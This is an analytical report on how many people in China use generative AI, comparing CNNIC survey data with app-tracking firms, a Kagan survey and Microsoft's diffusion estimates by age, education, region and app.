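Most people who took up AI in 2025 did not give up search, even if AI caused the entire fall in search users. The number of AI users rose by 353 million that year, nearly four times the size of that fall. In December, 1.125 billion people were online, of whom 602 million used AI and 782 million used search, so at least 259 million people, or 43% of AI users, used both.

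The number of searches could have fallen much further than the number of people who search. Someone who used to search ten times a day, and now searches once a month and asks Doubao everything else, is still a search engine user by CNNIC's definition.

Some of the fall could also reflect what people count as a search engine. CNNIC's 2025 AI report describes Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao as having essentially turned into search engines that can also write and do office work. A person who looks things up in Doubao may tell an interviewer that they don't use a search engine, even though Doubao searches the web for them. Search engines have meanwhile become more like chatbots. The same report says AI-generated content on Baidu's mobile results pages rose from 22% in January 2025 to 35% in April.

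Baidu's own figures don't show users leaving in the months when CNNIC's count fell. Its main app had 724 million monthly active users in March 2025, 7% more than a year earlier, according to CNNIC's 56th report. People also use the app to read news and watch videos, so its audience could grow while searches declined. Many of those who still search there now get answers written by AI.

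## Who uses AI and who does not

Students made up 30.1% of China's generative AI users in December 2025, nearly twice the share of any other occupational group, according to CNNIC's 57th report. The report also groups users by sex, age and education. This is still the newest profile available, because the published summaries of the 2026 report, including 郑's, do not break down the 700 million.

### The profile for December 2025

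Men were 50.3% of AI users and women 49.7%. Men were 51.2% of internet users, so women online were about two percentage points more likely than men online to use AI, a difference barely larger than sampling error could produce. China clearly has no large gap between men and women in AI use, at least among people who are online. Worldwide, 79% of men and 74% of women use the internet, according to the ITU figures that 王 reports.

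In December 2025, 61.4% of users, or 370 million people, had no college education. Those with junior secondary schooling made up 29.9% of all users, those with senior secondary or vocational schooling 18.8%, and those with primary schooling or less 12.7%. The remaining 38.6% had been to a junior college or university. People without a college education were also the majority in June 2025, though Newsgd listed "highly educated users" among the core groups when CNNIC published its figures for that month.

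Many of those 370 million are children who haven't finished school, since about 159 million users were 19 or younger. Even if all of these younger users are among the 370 million, that still leaves 211 million users aged 20 and over with secondary schooling or less. That is nearly half of adult users, so generative AI in China is not used mainly by graduates.

CNNIC's breakdown by occupation is more detailed. The numbers of people in the table are its percentages multiplied by 602 million.

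| Occupation | Share of AI users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30.1% | 181 million |
| Company managers and staff | 16.2% | 98 million |
| Self-employed and freelancers | 14.2% | 85 million |
| Retired or without a job | 14.0% | 84 million |
| Professional and technical staff | 7.6% | 46 million |
| Staff of government and public institutions | 5.2% | 31 million |
| Commercial service workers | 3.3% | 20 million |
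| Farming, forestry, herding and fishing | 2.3% | 14 million |
| Rural migrant workers | 1.9% | 11 million |
| Factory workers | 1.3% | 8 million |
| Other | 3.9% | 23 million |

Student users outnumbered users under 20 by 22 million, so at least that many students were 20 or older. Most users in the retired and jobless group were under 60. Only 31 million AI users were 60 or over, so at least 53 million of the 84 million people in this group were younger.

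Farmers, migrant workers and factory workers together made up 5.5% of users, or 33 million people. About as many users worked for the government and public institutions, although the three groups are a far larger part of the workforce. Someone who left a village for a factory job could fit two of the three categories, but counting that person in one rather than the other wouldn't change the combined total.

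### From shares of users to rates of use

These percentages are each group's share of all AI users, which depends on the group's size as well as how likely its members are to use AI. Students make up 30.1% of AI users, for example, but that is not the percentage of students who use AI. The rate of use within a group, whether students or farmers, is the number of AI users in it divided by the number of people in it.

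CNNIC publishes the ages of both AI users and internet users, so the rate of AI use can be calculated by age. People in their twenties made up 21.3% of the 602 million AI users, or about 128 million, and 12.8% of the 1.125 billion internet users, or about 144 million. This means that about 89% of internet users in their twenties used AI.

| Age | Share of AI users | AI users | Internet users | Rate of use among internet users |
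|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 19 | 26.4% | 159 million | 204 million | 78% |
| 20 to 29 | 21.3% | 128 million | 144 million | 89% |
| 30 to 39 | 22.0% | 132 million | 208 million | 64% |
| 40 to 49 | 15.1% | 91 million | 181 million | 50% |
| 50 to 59 | 10.1% | 61 million | 214 million | 28% |
| 60 and over | 5.1% | 31 million | 173 million | 18% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from CNNIC's rounded figures, and CNNIC did not publish them itself. If the survey had about 23,400 respondents, sampling error alone would be between one and two percentage points for each age group, and weighting could make it larger. Either way, the error would be far too small to explain the fall from 89% to 18% across age groups.

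The rate of generative AI use is 25 percentage points higher among internet users in their twenties than among those in their thirties. The two groups still make up similar shares of users, at 21.3% and 22.0%, because many more internet users are in their thirties. People in their fifties are the largest age group online, and nearly three-quarters of them had not used generative AI in the previous six months.

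The rates would be lower for the whole population, especially among older people, many of whom are offline. CNNIC's figures imply that about 116 million people aged 60 and over don't use the internet. Including them with the 173 million who do lowers the share of that age group who use AI to roughly a tenth.

The same calculation isn't possible for education or occupation, because the 57th report doesn't divide internet users that way.

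### Growth has moved to people over 40

The number of users aged 40 and over rose from about 131 million to 182 million in the second half of 2025, and their share of all users rose by 4.9 points. They made up only a quarter of users at the start of those six months but accounted for some 52 million of the 87 million users that generative AI gained.

The number of users aged 60 and over rose by 9.4 million to 30.9 million, an increase of 44%. China Daily's *China's records growth in internet users and AI technology* (2025) reports 161 million internet users of that age in June, so about 13.3% of them used generative AI then. By December the rate was 17.8%. The difference matches the 4.5-point rise that CNNIC reports, which supports the calculation above.

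Despite this growth, the gap in AI use between older internet users and those under 60 widened from roughly 38 percentage points to 42. The rate among those under 60 rose from about 51% to 60% over the same period, about twice as many points as among older users. The number of older people using AI is growing quickly in percentage terms mainly because so few used it before.

The number of AI users grew faster among college-educated people than among those with secondary schooling or less. In half a year, college-educated users increased by about 39 million, or 20%, while users with secondary schooling or less increased by 48 million, or 15%. CNNIC presents the growth among less educated users as evidence that AI is helping to make the benefits of the internet available to more people, but the college-educated share of all users also rose slightly, from 37.5% to 38.6%.

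The age profile of users has very probably kept shifting since December, when only about 61 million internet users under 30 were not using generative AI. CNNIC's two counts imply that the number of users rose by at least 98 million by mid-2026. If so, at least 37 million of the increase must have come from people aged 30 and over, unless many children and young adults came online for the first time. Further growth depends even more on older people, because nearly three-quarters of the 523 million internet users who did not use AI in December were 40 or over.

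### How many schoolchildren use AI?

A survey of pupils found lower AI use than CNNIC's data show for young people. The China Youth and Children Research Center questioned more than 8,500 primary and secondary pupils in seven regions, including Beijing and Guangdong, between June and August 2025. Zou (2026) reports in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* that more than 60% had used AI and nearly one in five used it regularly.

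The 78% calculated from CNNIC's data is for December, and use was growing fast between the two surveys. It also leaves out children who are offline and includes university students aged 18 and 19. But the pupil survey asked whether pupils had ever used "AI" in general, which should make its figure higher. Both results could be right, but they don't closely confirm each other.

CNNIC's figure also implies that many young children use AI. CNNIC counted about 47 million internet users aged six to roughly ten, and 156 million teenagers. If teenagers used AI at the same rate as people in their twenties, they would account for 139 million of the 159 million AI users under 20. The other 20 million would be younger children, or more than 40% of those online. If teenagers used AI less, the rate for younger children would be even higher. This is possible, but the number of young users is one of the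 less certain parts of the profile, because CNNIC doesn't explain how it interviews children.

In the pupil survey, fewer than a third of those who had used AI did so regularly, though the article doesn't define "regularly" and adults may differ. CNNIC's figures don't include frequency of use.

Zou also writes that 71% "among the respondents" use AI to complete homework. That can't be 71% of all pupils if only a little over 60% had ever used AI, so it is probably a share of those who had, which would be around 43% of all pupils. If the more than 35% who chat with AI or tell it about their feelings is also a share of AI users, it would be at least a fifth of all pupils.

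Even 60% would be a very large increase from the September 2024 survey of young internet users, where the rate did not exceed 26.1% at any level of schooling. The exact rise is uncertain because the samples and questions differ.

CNNIC also surveys minors through schools, a method better suited to children than telephone calls. It began this yearly survey with the Communist Youth League in 2018. CNNIC's *2020年全国未成年人互联网使用情况研究报告* (2021) describes a round that collected 35,120 valid questionnaires, 29,155 from minors and 5,965 from parents, and covered primary, secondary and vocational schools in all 31 provincial-level regions. A telephone sample of 23,400 people would include perhaps 3,500 internet users under 20.

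A school survey reaches pupils who have no phone number of their own, although they may be reluctant to admit in class that they use a chatbot to do their homework. The 2020 round predates today's chatbots, but it found that rural and urban minors were almost equally likely to be online. The gap between rural and urban adults is much larger.

### People who are offline

China's offline population fell by 22 million during 2025, to 279 million. Of the 216 million aged six or over, 53.6% were 60 or older, which leaves about 100 million aged six to 59.

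CNNIC asked those aged six and over why they were offline, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not using the internet | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Don't understand computers or the internet | 47.9% | 103 million |
| Limited education, such as not knowing pinyin | 30.2% | 65 million |
| No computer or other device | 19.5% | 42 million |
| Too old or too young | 19.2% | 41 million |
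| No need or no interest | 14.0% | 30 million |
| Physical difficulty | 7.8% | 17 million |

Only one in seven said they had no need for the internet or no interest in it. Most of the obstacles are practical. For example, many people type using pinyin, the system for spelling Chinese in Latin letters, and someone who never learned it at school may find a phone keyboard hard to use.

CNNIC argues that AI can help here, because people can speak to newer devices or show them pictures instead of typing. This could remove an obstacle for many of the 65 million who named limited education. It would help people without a device less, and those who find phones confusing would still have to find and open the assistant. CNNIC doesn't say how many people came online because of AI, and the 9.4 million additional AI users aged 60 and over could all have been online already.

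CNNIC asked people who don't use the internet what would persuade them to go online. The most common answers were easier contact with family (23.3%), access to specialist information (20.9%) and devices that are accessible to them (19.3%). Only 17.6% chose free training, although nearly half of the group say they don't understand the technology.

In December, 523 million people were online but didn't use AI, nearly twice the number who were offline. The 57th report doesn't explain why they don't use it. Some may not want or trust AI, and others may use it without realising.

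### The gap between town and countryside

CNNIC doesn't publish the number of AI users in rural areas, but its figures on internet access and digital skills suggest that a much smaller share of people use AI there than in towns. In December 2025, 85.1% of urban residents and 69.5% of rural residents used the internet, a gap of 15.6 points, down from 23.7 points four years earlier. 王 reports a somewhat larger gap worldwide for 2026, with 82% of urban and 63% of rural people online, though the ITU and CNNIC define internet use differently.

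About half of China's offline population, some 138 million people, live in the countryside, though only about a third of the total population does. Network coverage is no longer the main reason they are offline, since all townships and 95% of administrative villages have 5G. CNNIC also calculates that the cost of fixed and mobile broadband fell from 17.9% of average rural disposable income to 2.6% in ten years.

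Urban and rural residents differ more in digital skills than in internet access. CNNIC asked internet users about eleven digital skills, ranging from copying and pasting to writing computer programs. Among urban users, 57.8% were proficient in at least one, compared with 33.2% of rural users, a gap of 24.6 points. About 49% of all urban residents were both online and proficient in at least one of the skills, compared with 23% of rural residents.

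Digital skills and AI use are both lower among older internet users, and the gaps are similar. Of internet users in their twenties, 80.3% were proficient in at least one digital skill and 89% used AI, compared with 20.3% and 18% of those aged 60 and over. If AI use also varied with skills between rural and urban areas, about 35% of rural internet users and 61% of urban ones would have used it in December. That would mean around 110 million rural AI users, or a quarter of the rural population, compared with just over half of the urban population.

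This estimate is rough. Using a chatbot may take less skill than the tasks on CNNIC's list, in which case the rural rate would be higher. The number of rural internet users also varies between surveys. China Daily gave 322 million for June 2025 and described the number as growing consistently, but CNNIC counted 314 million in December. Eight million villagers are unlikely to have given up the internet in six months, so sampling error or migration to towns probably explains much of the fall.

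## What app measurements and company figures show

Records of app use are a useful check on CNNIC's telephone survey because they don't depend on memory or on what people understand by "generative AI". The most widely quoted records come from QuestMobile, the data firm that CNNIC cites for time spent in AI apps. 杨 reports that QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly active users of AI-native apps in June 2026, 85.4% more than a year earlier. These are apps built around an AI model, such as Doubao, as opposed to AI features inside other apps or phones.

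### Devices are not people

Firms like QuestMobile typically record which apps run on a large sample of devices and scale the results up to the whole country. A monthly active user is a device or account that opened an app at least once that month. QuestMobile's public summaries give no sample size or margin of error. The first-quarter report from its rival iResearch (艾瑞咨询), *中国移动互联网流量季度报告* (2026), gives a little more detail, listing its main source as a database that monitors behaviour on computers and smart devices.

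When QuestMobile combines apps, it counts someone who uses several of them once. In the first half of 2026, WeChat had 1.154 billion monthly users and QQ, Tencent's older messaging app, had 627 million, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). Those figures add up to 1.78 billion, far more than China's population, but QuestMobile's June total for all of Tencent's apps was only 1.281 billion. It is much harder to tell that a work phone and a private phone belong to the same person.

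The totals suggest that many such duplicates remain. QuestMobile counted 1.276 billion mobile internet users in December 2025, according to DoNews' *QuestMobile*, a list of report summaries. CNNIC's survey found 1.125 billion internet users that month. *2026H1中国移动互联网流量半年报告* (2026), by iResearch (艾瑞咨询), gives 1.472 billion "independent devices" for June 2026, about 67 million more than the population of mainland China.

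CNNIC's count of internet users may also be too low, since the alternative rate of internet use it gives for international comparison would mean about 1.29 billion people online. But QuestMobile also reports more users for some individual apps than CNNIC does for their whole category, although an app should have fewer users in one month than its category has in six months. QuestMobile gives WeChat 1.154 billion monthly users, while 1.094 billion people told CNNIC they used any instant messaging service. It gives Taobao 983 million, compared with CNNIC's 937 million online shoppers. Both app figures are about 5% above CNNIC's.

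Other errors lower the count. If three family members use Doubao on a shared phone, they are counted as one device. The records also can't show who was using the phone, and app openings don't show whether anyone typed a question.

Interviews and device records give different figures even for how long people spend online. In December 2025, internet users told CNNIC they were online for 32.5 hours a week, or about 144 hours over the month. QuestMobile recorded 186.2 hours per user. People probably underestimate their own use, but device records also count time when a video is playing and nobody is watching.

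### Comparing 499 million with 700 million

A monthly count of users should be lower than CNNIC's six-month count for January to June, because many people who tried an AI app in February may not have used one in June.

The two kinds of count can be compared for December 2025. CNNIC found that 86.0% of its generative AI users, or about 518 million people, had used an AI app in the previous six months. It also reported that total time in such apps had risen by 510 million hours in a year, or 176.7%, which implies a total of about 800 million hours for December. Dividing that total by QuestMobile's average of 143.2 minutes per user gives about 335 million monthly users, or 65% of the 518 million.

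If 86.0% of the 700 million users in mid-2026 had used an app, that would be about 602 million people. QuestMobile's figure for June, 499 million, is 83% of that. If duplicate devices inflate this figure by between 5% (as with WeChat and Taobao) and 14% (as with all mobile users), the true number for June was between 438 million and 475 million. The other 127 million to 164 million people would then have used an AI app earlier in the half-year but not in June.

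A gap of that size is plausible, especially after February's promotional campaigns. QuestMobile's data are therefore consistent with 700 million users, but equally consistent with 650 million.

The two sources differ much more on other types of product. QuestMobile's September figures in the table come from *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026). QuestMobile's web figures cover only computers, so the two sources' web figures aren't fully comparable.

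| Product type | CNNIC, six months to December 2025 | QuestMobile, June 2026 | Change in a year to June | QuestMobile, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI apps | 518 million | 499 million | +85.4% | 546 million |
| Phone makers' assistants | 249 million | 755 million | +14.0% | 783 million |
| Web versions | 203 million | – | −22.8% | – |
| PC programs | 149 million | 18 million | +20.1% | 26 million |
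| Plug-ins in other apps | 137 million | – | −7.9% | 639 million |

QuestMobile counts about three times as many users of phone makers' assistants as CNNIC does. Many of these people probably don't know that they are using AI. According to 杨's summary, phone makers are strengthening "unconscious triggering", in which the phone offers suggestions the user didn't ask for. One example, OPPO's Xiaobu Suggestions, had 115 million monthly users in September, up 139.9% from a year earlier. QuestMobile may count someone who taps a suggested shortcut as a user, while that person honestly tells CNNIC that they have never used generative AI. The same is true of people who use plug-ins, such as the AI features for paying bills in the payment app Alipay.

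For PC programs, by contrast, CNNIC's number is the higher one, at eight times QuestMobile's. The longer period is unlikely to explain such a large difference. CNNIC calls this category 客户端应用 ("client application"), but Chinese speakers also use 客户端 for phone apps, so some respondents may have been thinking of Doubao on their phones.

QuestMobile's categories have also changed. In March 2025 it counted 591 million users of native apps, according to 天天值得买's *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告* (2026). But a year-on-year rise of 85.4% to 499 million implies only 269 million in June 2025. The earlier category evidently included phone makers' assistants, since it ranked Huawei's Xiaoyi and OPPO's Xiaobu just behind DeepSeek. The fall from 591 million to 499 million therefore doesn't show that AI apps lost users.

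The user count depends heavily on which products are included. *QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告* (杨, 2026) reports that QuestMobile's broadest category, "AI general assistants" in all their forms, had 1.16 billion monthly users in September 2026, more than all the internet users CNNIC counts in China.

Other firms' totals for AI apps are also higher than QuestMobile's. iResearch put the AI sector at 831 million in June, up 62% in a year. The data firm Analysys counted 577 million monthly users after a temporary dip in June, according to 김 (2026). *中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명* describes this as more than half of China's mobile internet users, but it is 45% of the 1.282 billion mobile internet users QuestMobile counts.

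### Doubao, Qwen, DeepSeek and Yuanbao

Doubao, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, is by far the largest AI app in China. Beijing Youth Daily's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), on the Beijing city government's website, also reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026. The article doesn't name a source, but its figure matches QuestMobile's, so it probably isn't independent confirmation or ByteDance's own count.

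The figure's date is slightly uncertain. TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) dates the 499 million to May, while 杨 gives the same total and growth rate for June.

The data firm Xsignal has higher figures for the same apps. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), an article for the Beijing News, uses its data.

| App | Owner | QuestMobile, first half of 2026 | Xsignal, June 2026 | QuestMobile, September 2026 |
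|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 382 million | 528 million | 419 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 167 million | over 200 million | 158 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 130 million | 165 million | 123 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | – | 79 million | – |

Xsignal's figure for Doubao includes the website as well as the app, which explains at least some of the 146 million difference. It may also count people twice if they use Doubao on both a phone and a computer.

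Adding up the user totals of different apps overstates the number of people, because many people use more than one. In QuestMobile's half-year figures, the totals for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek add up to 679 million, 180 million more than the number of people who used any AI-native app. At least 90 million people must therefore have used two or more of the three, even allowing for those who used all three. In September the three totals happen to add up to 700 million, the same as CNNIC's headline figure, but at most 546 million different people used the apps.

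Adding up the users of more apps increases the double counting. Xsignal found 13 Chinese AI apps with more than 10 million monthly users each in June. The ByteDance and Alibaba apps among them had a combined 1.019 billion monthly users, 74.4% of the total for all 13. That puts the total at about 1.37 billion, almost the population of mainland China. 杜 and 罗 themselves warn that this kind of addition counts some people several times.

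Companies know exactly how many accounts use their products, but they choose when to publish and what to count. Tencent announced that Yuanbao had over 50 million daily and 114 million monthly users at the end of its Spring Festival campaign, when the numbers were unusually high. In November, Tencent reported more than 10 million daily users for WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, and ByteDance reported more than eight million for Doubao Work, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026).

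Office tools are one area where device records and the survey roughly agree. QuestMobile counted 142 million monthly users of AI office products in September 2026. In CNNIC's survey for December 2025, 196 million people had used AI for work summaries, minutes or slides in the previous six months. The categories aren't the same, but the monthly figure is lower, as expected for a shorter period.

### What the Spring Festival campaigns did

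China's internet companies competed for AI users around the Lunar New Year in February 2026 by giving away cash, buying advertising and rewarding people for inviting friends. Tencent spent 1 billion yuan on cash gifts for Yuanbao users and spread the offer through WeChat. DianDian, an app analytics firm, describes the subsidies as an attempt to move people from "trying new things" to "daily use".

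Qwen's user numbers changed the most. Xsignal counted 72 million monthly Qwen users in January and 322 million in February. The count dropped to between 170 million and 190 million when the campaign ended, then passed 200 million again in June, nearly three times the January figure.

About half of Qwen's February gain of 250 million users remained in June. This figure doesn't track the same people over time, as a true retention rate would. Some of the June users may have joined in the spring, in which case the campaign kept fewer than half of the people it brought in.

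Yuanbao did worse than Qwen. It had 79 million users in June, nearly 40% fewer than at its February peak, according to Xsignal. Spending doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen accounted for 35.9% of direct advertising by the ten biggest AI advertisers in the first half of the year and Yuanbao for 32.8%, according to QuestMobile figures reported by 杨.

In Xsignal's data, Doubao grew by almost 60% between January and June and stayed at around 500 million users from March onwards. DeepSeek had its half-year peak in April, when it released a preview of its V4 model, and then returned to about 160 million. Neither app lost users as sharply as Yuanbao did.

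The campaigns could have raised CNNIC's total for mid-2026. If its interviews covered roughly January to June, a person who used Qwen once in February for a cash gift would count as a generative AI user. The effect must be smaller than the 130 million users that Qwen lost, because many of them probably used Doubao or another AI product anyway. If CNNIC conducts its next survey in December 2026 as usual, the six months it covers will not include February, so it will not count people who used AI only during the campaigns.

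### Is AI an everyday habit?

The 人民邮电报 article that treats 50% adoption as a sign of acceptance also argues that generative AI has moved from trial to regular use, and calls it the everyday choice of 700 million people. But the article relies on a theory of how innovations spread, which deals with when people take up a technology, not how often they use it, and CNNIC's 50% includes occasional users.

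Time spent is a better test of use. QuestMobile's averages in CNNIC's data for December 2025 are 143.2 minutes a month per user in AI-native apps, 34.7 minutes in plug-ins and 5.7 minutes in phone makers' assistants. That is less than five minutes a day in AI-native apps, about one minute in plug-ins and 11 seconds in phone assistants. Users spend the least time in phone makers' assistants, even though these are the largest category in QuestMobile's count.

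Use of AI-native apps has grown over the past year, though not steadily. The figures for September 2025 are calculated from QuestMobile's growth rates.

| Month | Minutes per user | Uses per user |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 120 | 55 |
| December 2025 | 143.2 | – |
| First half of 2026 | 183 | 92.7 |
| September 2026 | 173.5 | 88.2 |

Most of this growth came before CNNIC's rate passed 50%, and time per user was about 5% lower in September than in the half-year report. New users may spend less time than existing ones, so the fall doesn't show that people are losing interest. There is no sign in the figures that habits changed when adoption reached 50%.

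The average of 88.2 uses a month, or nearly three a day, covers all the AI-native apps a person uses, so it is higher than the figure for any of the main apps. In September, users opened Doubao 72.0 times on average and spent 132.5 minutes in it, while DeepSeek users opened it 65.9 times and spent 136.7 minutes, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). Multiplying the average minutes by each app's user numbers shows that Doubao and DeepSeek together took up about three-quarters of all time spent in AI-native apps.

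Other apps are much further from daily use. Yuanbao users opened it an average of 38.7 times in September, and users of Kimi, a chatbot from the start-up Moonshot AI, opened it 26.2 times, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Qwen and Baidu's Wenxin were both below 20. Even if no one opened Qwen more than once a day, the average user left it unopened on more than ten days of the month.

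Doubao's figures also show how new users can lower the average time per user. Between June and September that average fell by 7.8%, but the app's users rose from 382 million to 419 million, so total time in the app rose by about 1%. DeepSeek's time per user rose by 9.5% while it lost users, perhaps because those who left had used it least.

Averages can't show how many people use AI every day, since a few heavy users can raise them a lot. The ratio of daily to monthly users is more informative, but few figures are public. Tencent's numbers for Yuanbao in February give a ratio of at least 44%, but the company was paying people to open the app at the time. WorkBuddy's 10 million daily users in November were 31% of the 32 million monthly users that QuestMobile counted in September. The true ratio may be lower if WorkBuddy gained monthly users in between.

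Applying these two ratios to the 546 million users of AI-native apps gives about 170 million to 240 million users on an average day. The estimate is rough, and the ratio for Doubao could well be higher, because people open it almost twice as often as Yuanbao. But even a ratio of 60% would give about 330 million daily users, fewer than half of CNNIC's 700 million.

iResearch's figures point the other way on growth. In June 2026 its time per user in the AI sector was 19% lower than a year before and the number of uses 15% lower. iResearch attributes this to people moving from trying AI out to using it "rationally". Its AI sector is larger than QuestMobile's AI-native category and may contain more products that people rarely open. The number of users also rose by 62%, so total time would still have grown by about 31%. QuestMobile's data for September imply that total time in AI-native apps rose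 by more than 160%. Both firms thus show more AI use overall, but they disagree on whether the typical user is using it more.

AI also takes up little of people's time compared with entertainment. In CNNIC's figures for December 2025, people spent about 76 billion hours on short video, roughly 95 times the 800 million hours they spent in AI apps. Time spent understates AI's importance, because a chatbot can answer a question in two minutes, while video apps are designed to keep people watching. How often people open apps is a fairer measure. In the first half of 2026, AI-native apps took up about 1.6% of their users' mobile time but accounted for 3.4% of the times those users opened any app. Both shares assume that these people use their phones as much as the average mobile user.

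## What other surveys and foreign estimates find

Estimates of the share of people in China who use generative AI range from about one in six to almost nine in ten. Microsoft produced the lowest estimate, mainly from records of Windows computers, and an American research firm produced the highest by surveying adult internet users. CNNIC's rate is just over 50%.

### A survey that finds 89%

In 2026, 89% of online adults in China had used AI tools in the past year, compared with 86% in India and 79% in South Korea, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026). All three figures come from surveys by Kagan, the company's media research group.

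Kagan's 89% is far above the rate in CNNIC's data for a comparable group. CNNIC counted about 920 million internet users aged 20 and over in December 2025, of whom about 443 million, or 48%, used generative AI. Even if all 98 million users added by mid-2026 were in this age group, the rate would be only about 59%. If Kagan's rate applied to all 920 million, China would have about 819 million adult users, well over CNNIC's total for all ages.

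Kagan asks about a full year and CNNIC about six months, but this difference probably explains little. Kagan also asked respondents how they mainly use AI, and S&P Global Market Intelligence reports that few chose the option for people who had tried it and stopped. Most non-users had never tried AI.

The sample is a more likely explanation. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how Kagan found them, but surveys of "online adults" normally use web panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires. Panel members tend to spend a lot of time online and to be comfortable with new apps. In China they are also likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than the average internet user. A firm can weight its results to correct for age and sex, but not easily for an interest in technology.

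CNNIC's figures show roughly how much age alone could matter. A sample of only internet users aged 20 to 39 would have shown a rate of about 74% in December 2025. If use in that group then grew as fast as the national total, the rate would have been about 86% by mid-2026. So a panel with few older people and a majority who are keen on technology could easily produce 89%.

Some evidence suggests that Kagan's sample contains many office workers. Of the AI users Kagan surveyed in China, 51% use AI both at work and privately, and at least another 10% use it only for work. CNNIC's main work category, which covers summaries, minutes and slides, includes at most 44% of users aged 20 and over. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people also use AI for other tasks at work, but a panel of educated, employed adults would produce a difference in this direction.

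Kagan's figure has "nearly doubled" since 2024, so it must have been around 45% that year, about twice the 22% of internet users that CNNIC reported for December 2024. Both series show rapid growth, but Kagan's can't rise much further because all but 11% of its respondents in China already use generative AI.

### Use in China, India and South Korea

The Kagan survey is more useful for comparing what people do with AI, because users in three countries answered similar questions. The percentages are shares of AI users, except in the first row.

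| | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online adults who use AI | 89% | 86% | 79% |
| Research and general questions | 49% | 62% | 61% |
| Writing or editing emails, résumés and reports | 48% | 64% | 25% |
| Making images or video | 31% | 52% | 21% |
| Writing or testing code | 16% | 39% | 13% |
| Using both separate AI tools and AI built into other products | 38% | 18% | 21% |
| Paying for at least one AI tool | 24% | 44% | 34% |

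Indian users named more uses than Chinese users in all four categories of activity. Some of this difference may reflect who joins a panel in India, where a smaller share of the population is online and many respondents may work with computers. That would fit the very high share of Indian users who use AI for code. About a quarter of users in each country said they use AI for companionship, a purpose CNNIC's list doesn't include.

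Chinese users were the most likely to use both standalone chatbots and AI built into other products, and the least likely to pay. Both results fit a market where internet companies compete by adding free AI to apps that people already have.

Asking questions is the most common use in China in both surveys, at 49% in Kagan's and 76.0% in CNNIC's. Kagan's respondents were less likely to make images or video (31% against 47.8%) and more likely to work on code (16% against 10.8%). The surveys differ in both samples and wording, and someone who asks Doubao for a recipe may not think of it as "research". CNNIC's finding that asking questions is the most common use therefore looks sound, but the exact figure of 76% depends on how the interviewer describes the activity.

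S&P Global Market Intelligence also reports that a solid majority of AI users in the three countries use it at least several times a week and only a small percentage use it once a month or less. CNNIC publishes no comparable figures. App records suggest that China has more occasional users than the survey found, and a panel of heavy internet users would contain fewer of them.

### How Microsoft arrives at one in six

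Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 16.4% of people aged 15 to 64 in China used AI in the first three months of 2026, up from 15.4% in the first half of 2025 and 16.3% in the second half. China ranks 69th of 147 economies, level with Guatemala and Peru and below the world average of 17.8%.

A newer edition, for the second quarter of 2026, came out on 21 September. The world average rose to 18.8%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Press coverage of that edition gives no figure for China, so 16.4% is the newest available.

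Microsoft does not interview anyone. Its method, which Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out in full, starts from usage records that Windows computers send to the company and scales them up in several steps:

1. Microsoft calculates what share of its users in a country visited one of 19 AI tools. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month.
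2. It corrects for people who refuse to share their data. Where the share who agree is below the global average, Microsoft mixes the country's result with the world's. If people in a country agree half as often as the average, its own records count for half of the estimate and the world average for the other half.
3. It multiplies the result by a factor between about 0.1 and 1 that reflects how many computers and tablets the country has per working-age person.
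4. It estimates phone use from the ratio of phone to computer traffic on the web.
5. It adds the computer and phone shares and subtracts an estimate of the people who appear in both.

The last step treats the use of AI on computers and on phones as statistically independent. If D is the share of people who use AI on a computer and M the share who use it on a phone, the result is:

Total share = D + M − D × M

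Suppose that 20% of a country's Windows users visit an AI tool and the factor for computers is 0.5. Then D is 10%. If phones carry one and a half times as much web traffic as computers, M is 15%, and the total is 10% + 15% − 1.5%, or 23.5%. Well over half of that estimate comes from phones, although it uses no direct observations of people using AI on them.

According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the 90-minute rule applies to all the activity that Microsoft records, not to time spent on AI. It is meant to exclude computers that people hardly use. Microsoft counts someone as an AI user after a single visit to ChatGPT, so its threshold for use is about as low as CNNIC's. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) wrongly describes the estimates as showing how many people use AI daily.

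### What the records miss in China

The list of 19 tools that Misra and colleagues published includes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen (under its older name, Tongyi Qianwen) and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, along with foreign products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It leaves out Kimi, Tencent's Yuanbao and Doubao. By QuestMobile's count, about three-quarters of the monthly users of AI-native apps used Doubao in the first half of 2026.

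The effect is visible in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which gives DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market in the second half of 2025. That can't be right for the whole market. Kagan's respondents named Doubao and DeepSeek as the tools they used most, and at least a fifth of the AI users in its survey used each of four other tools. QuestMobile ranked DeepSeek third in the first half of 2026, behind Doubao and Qwen. The 89% figure makes sense only as a share of the tools that Microsoft tracks, probably on computers.

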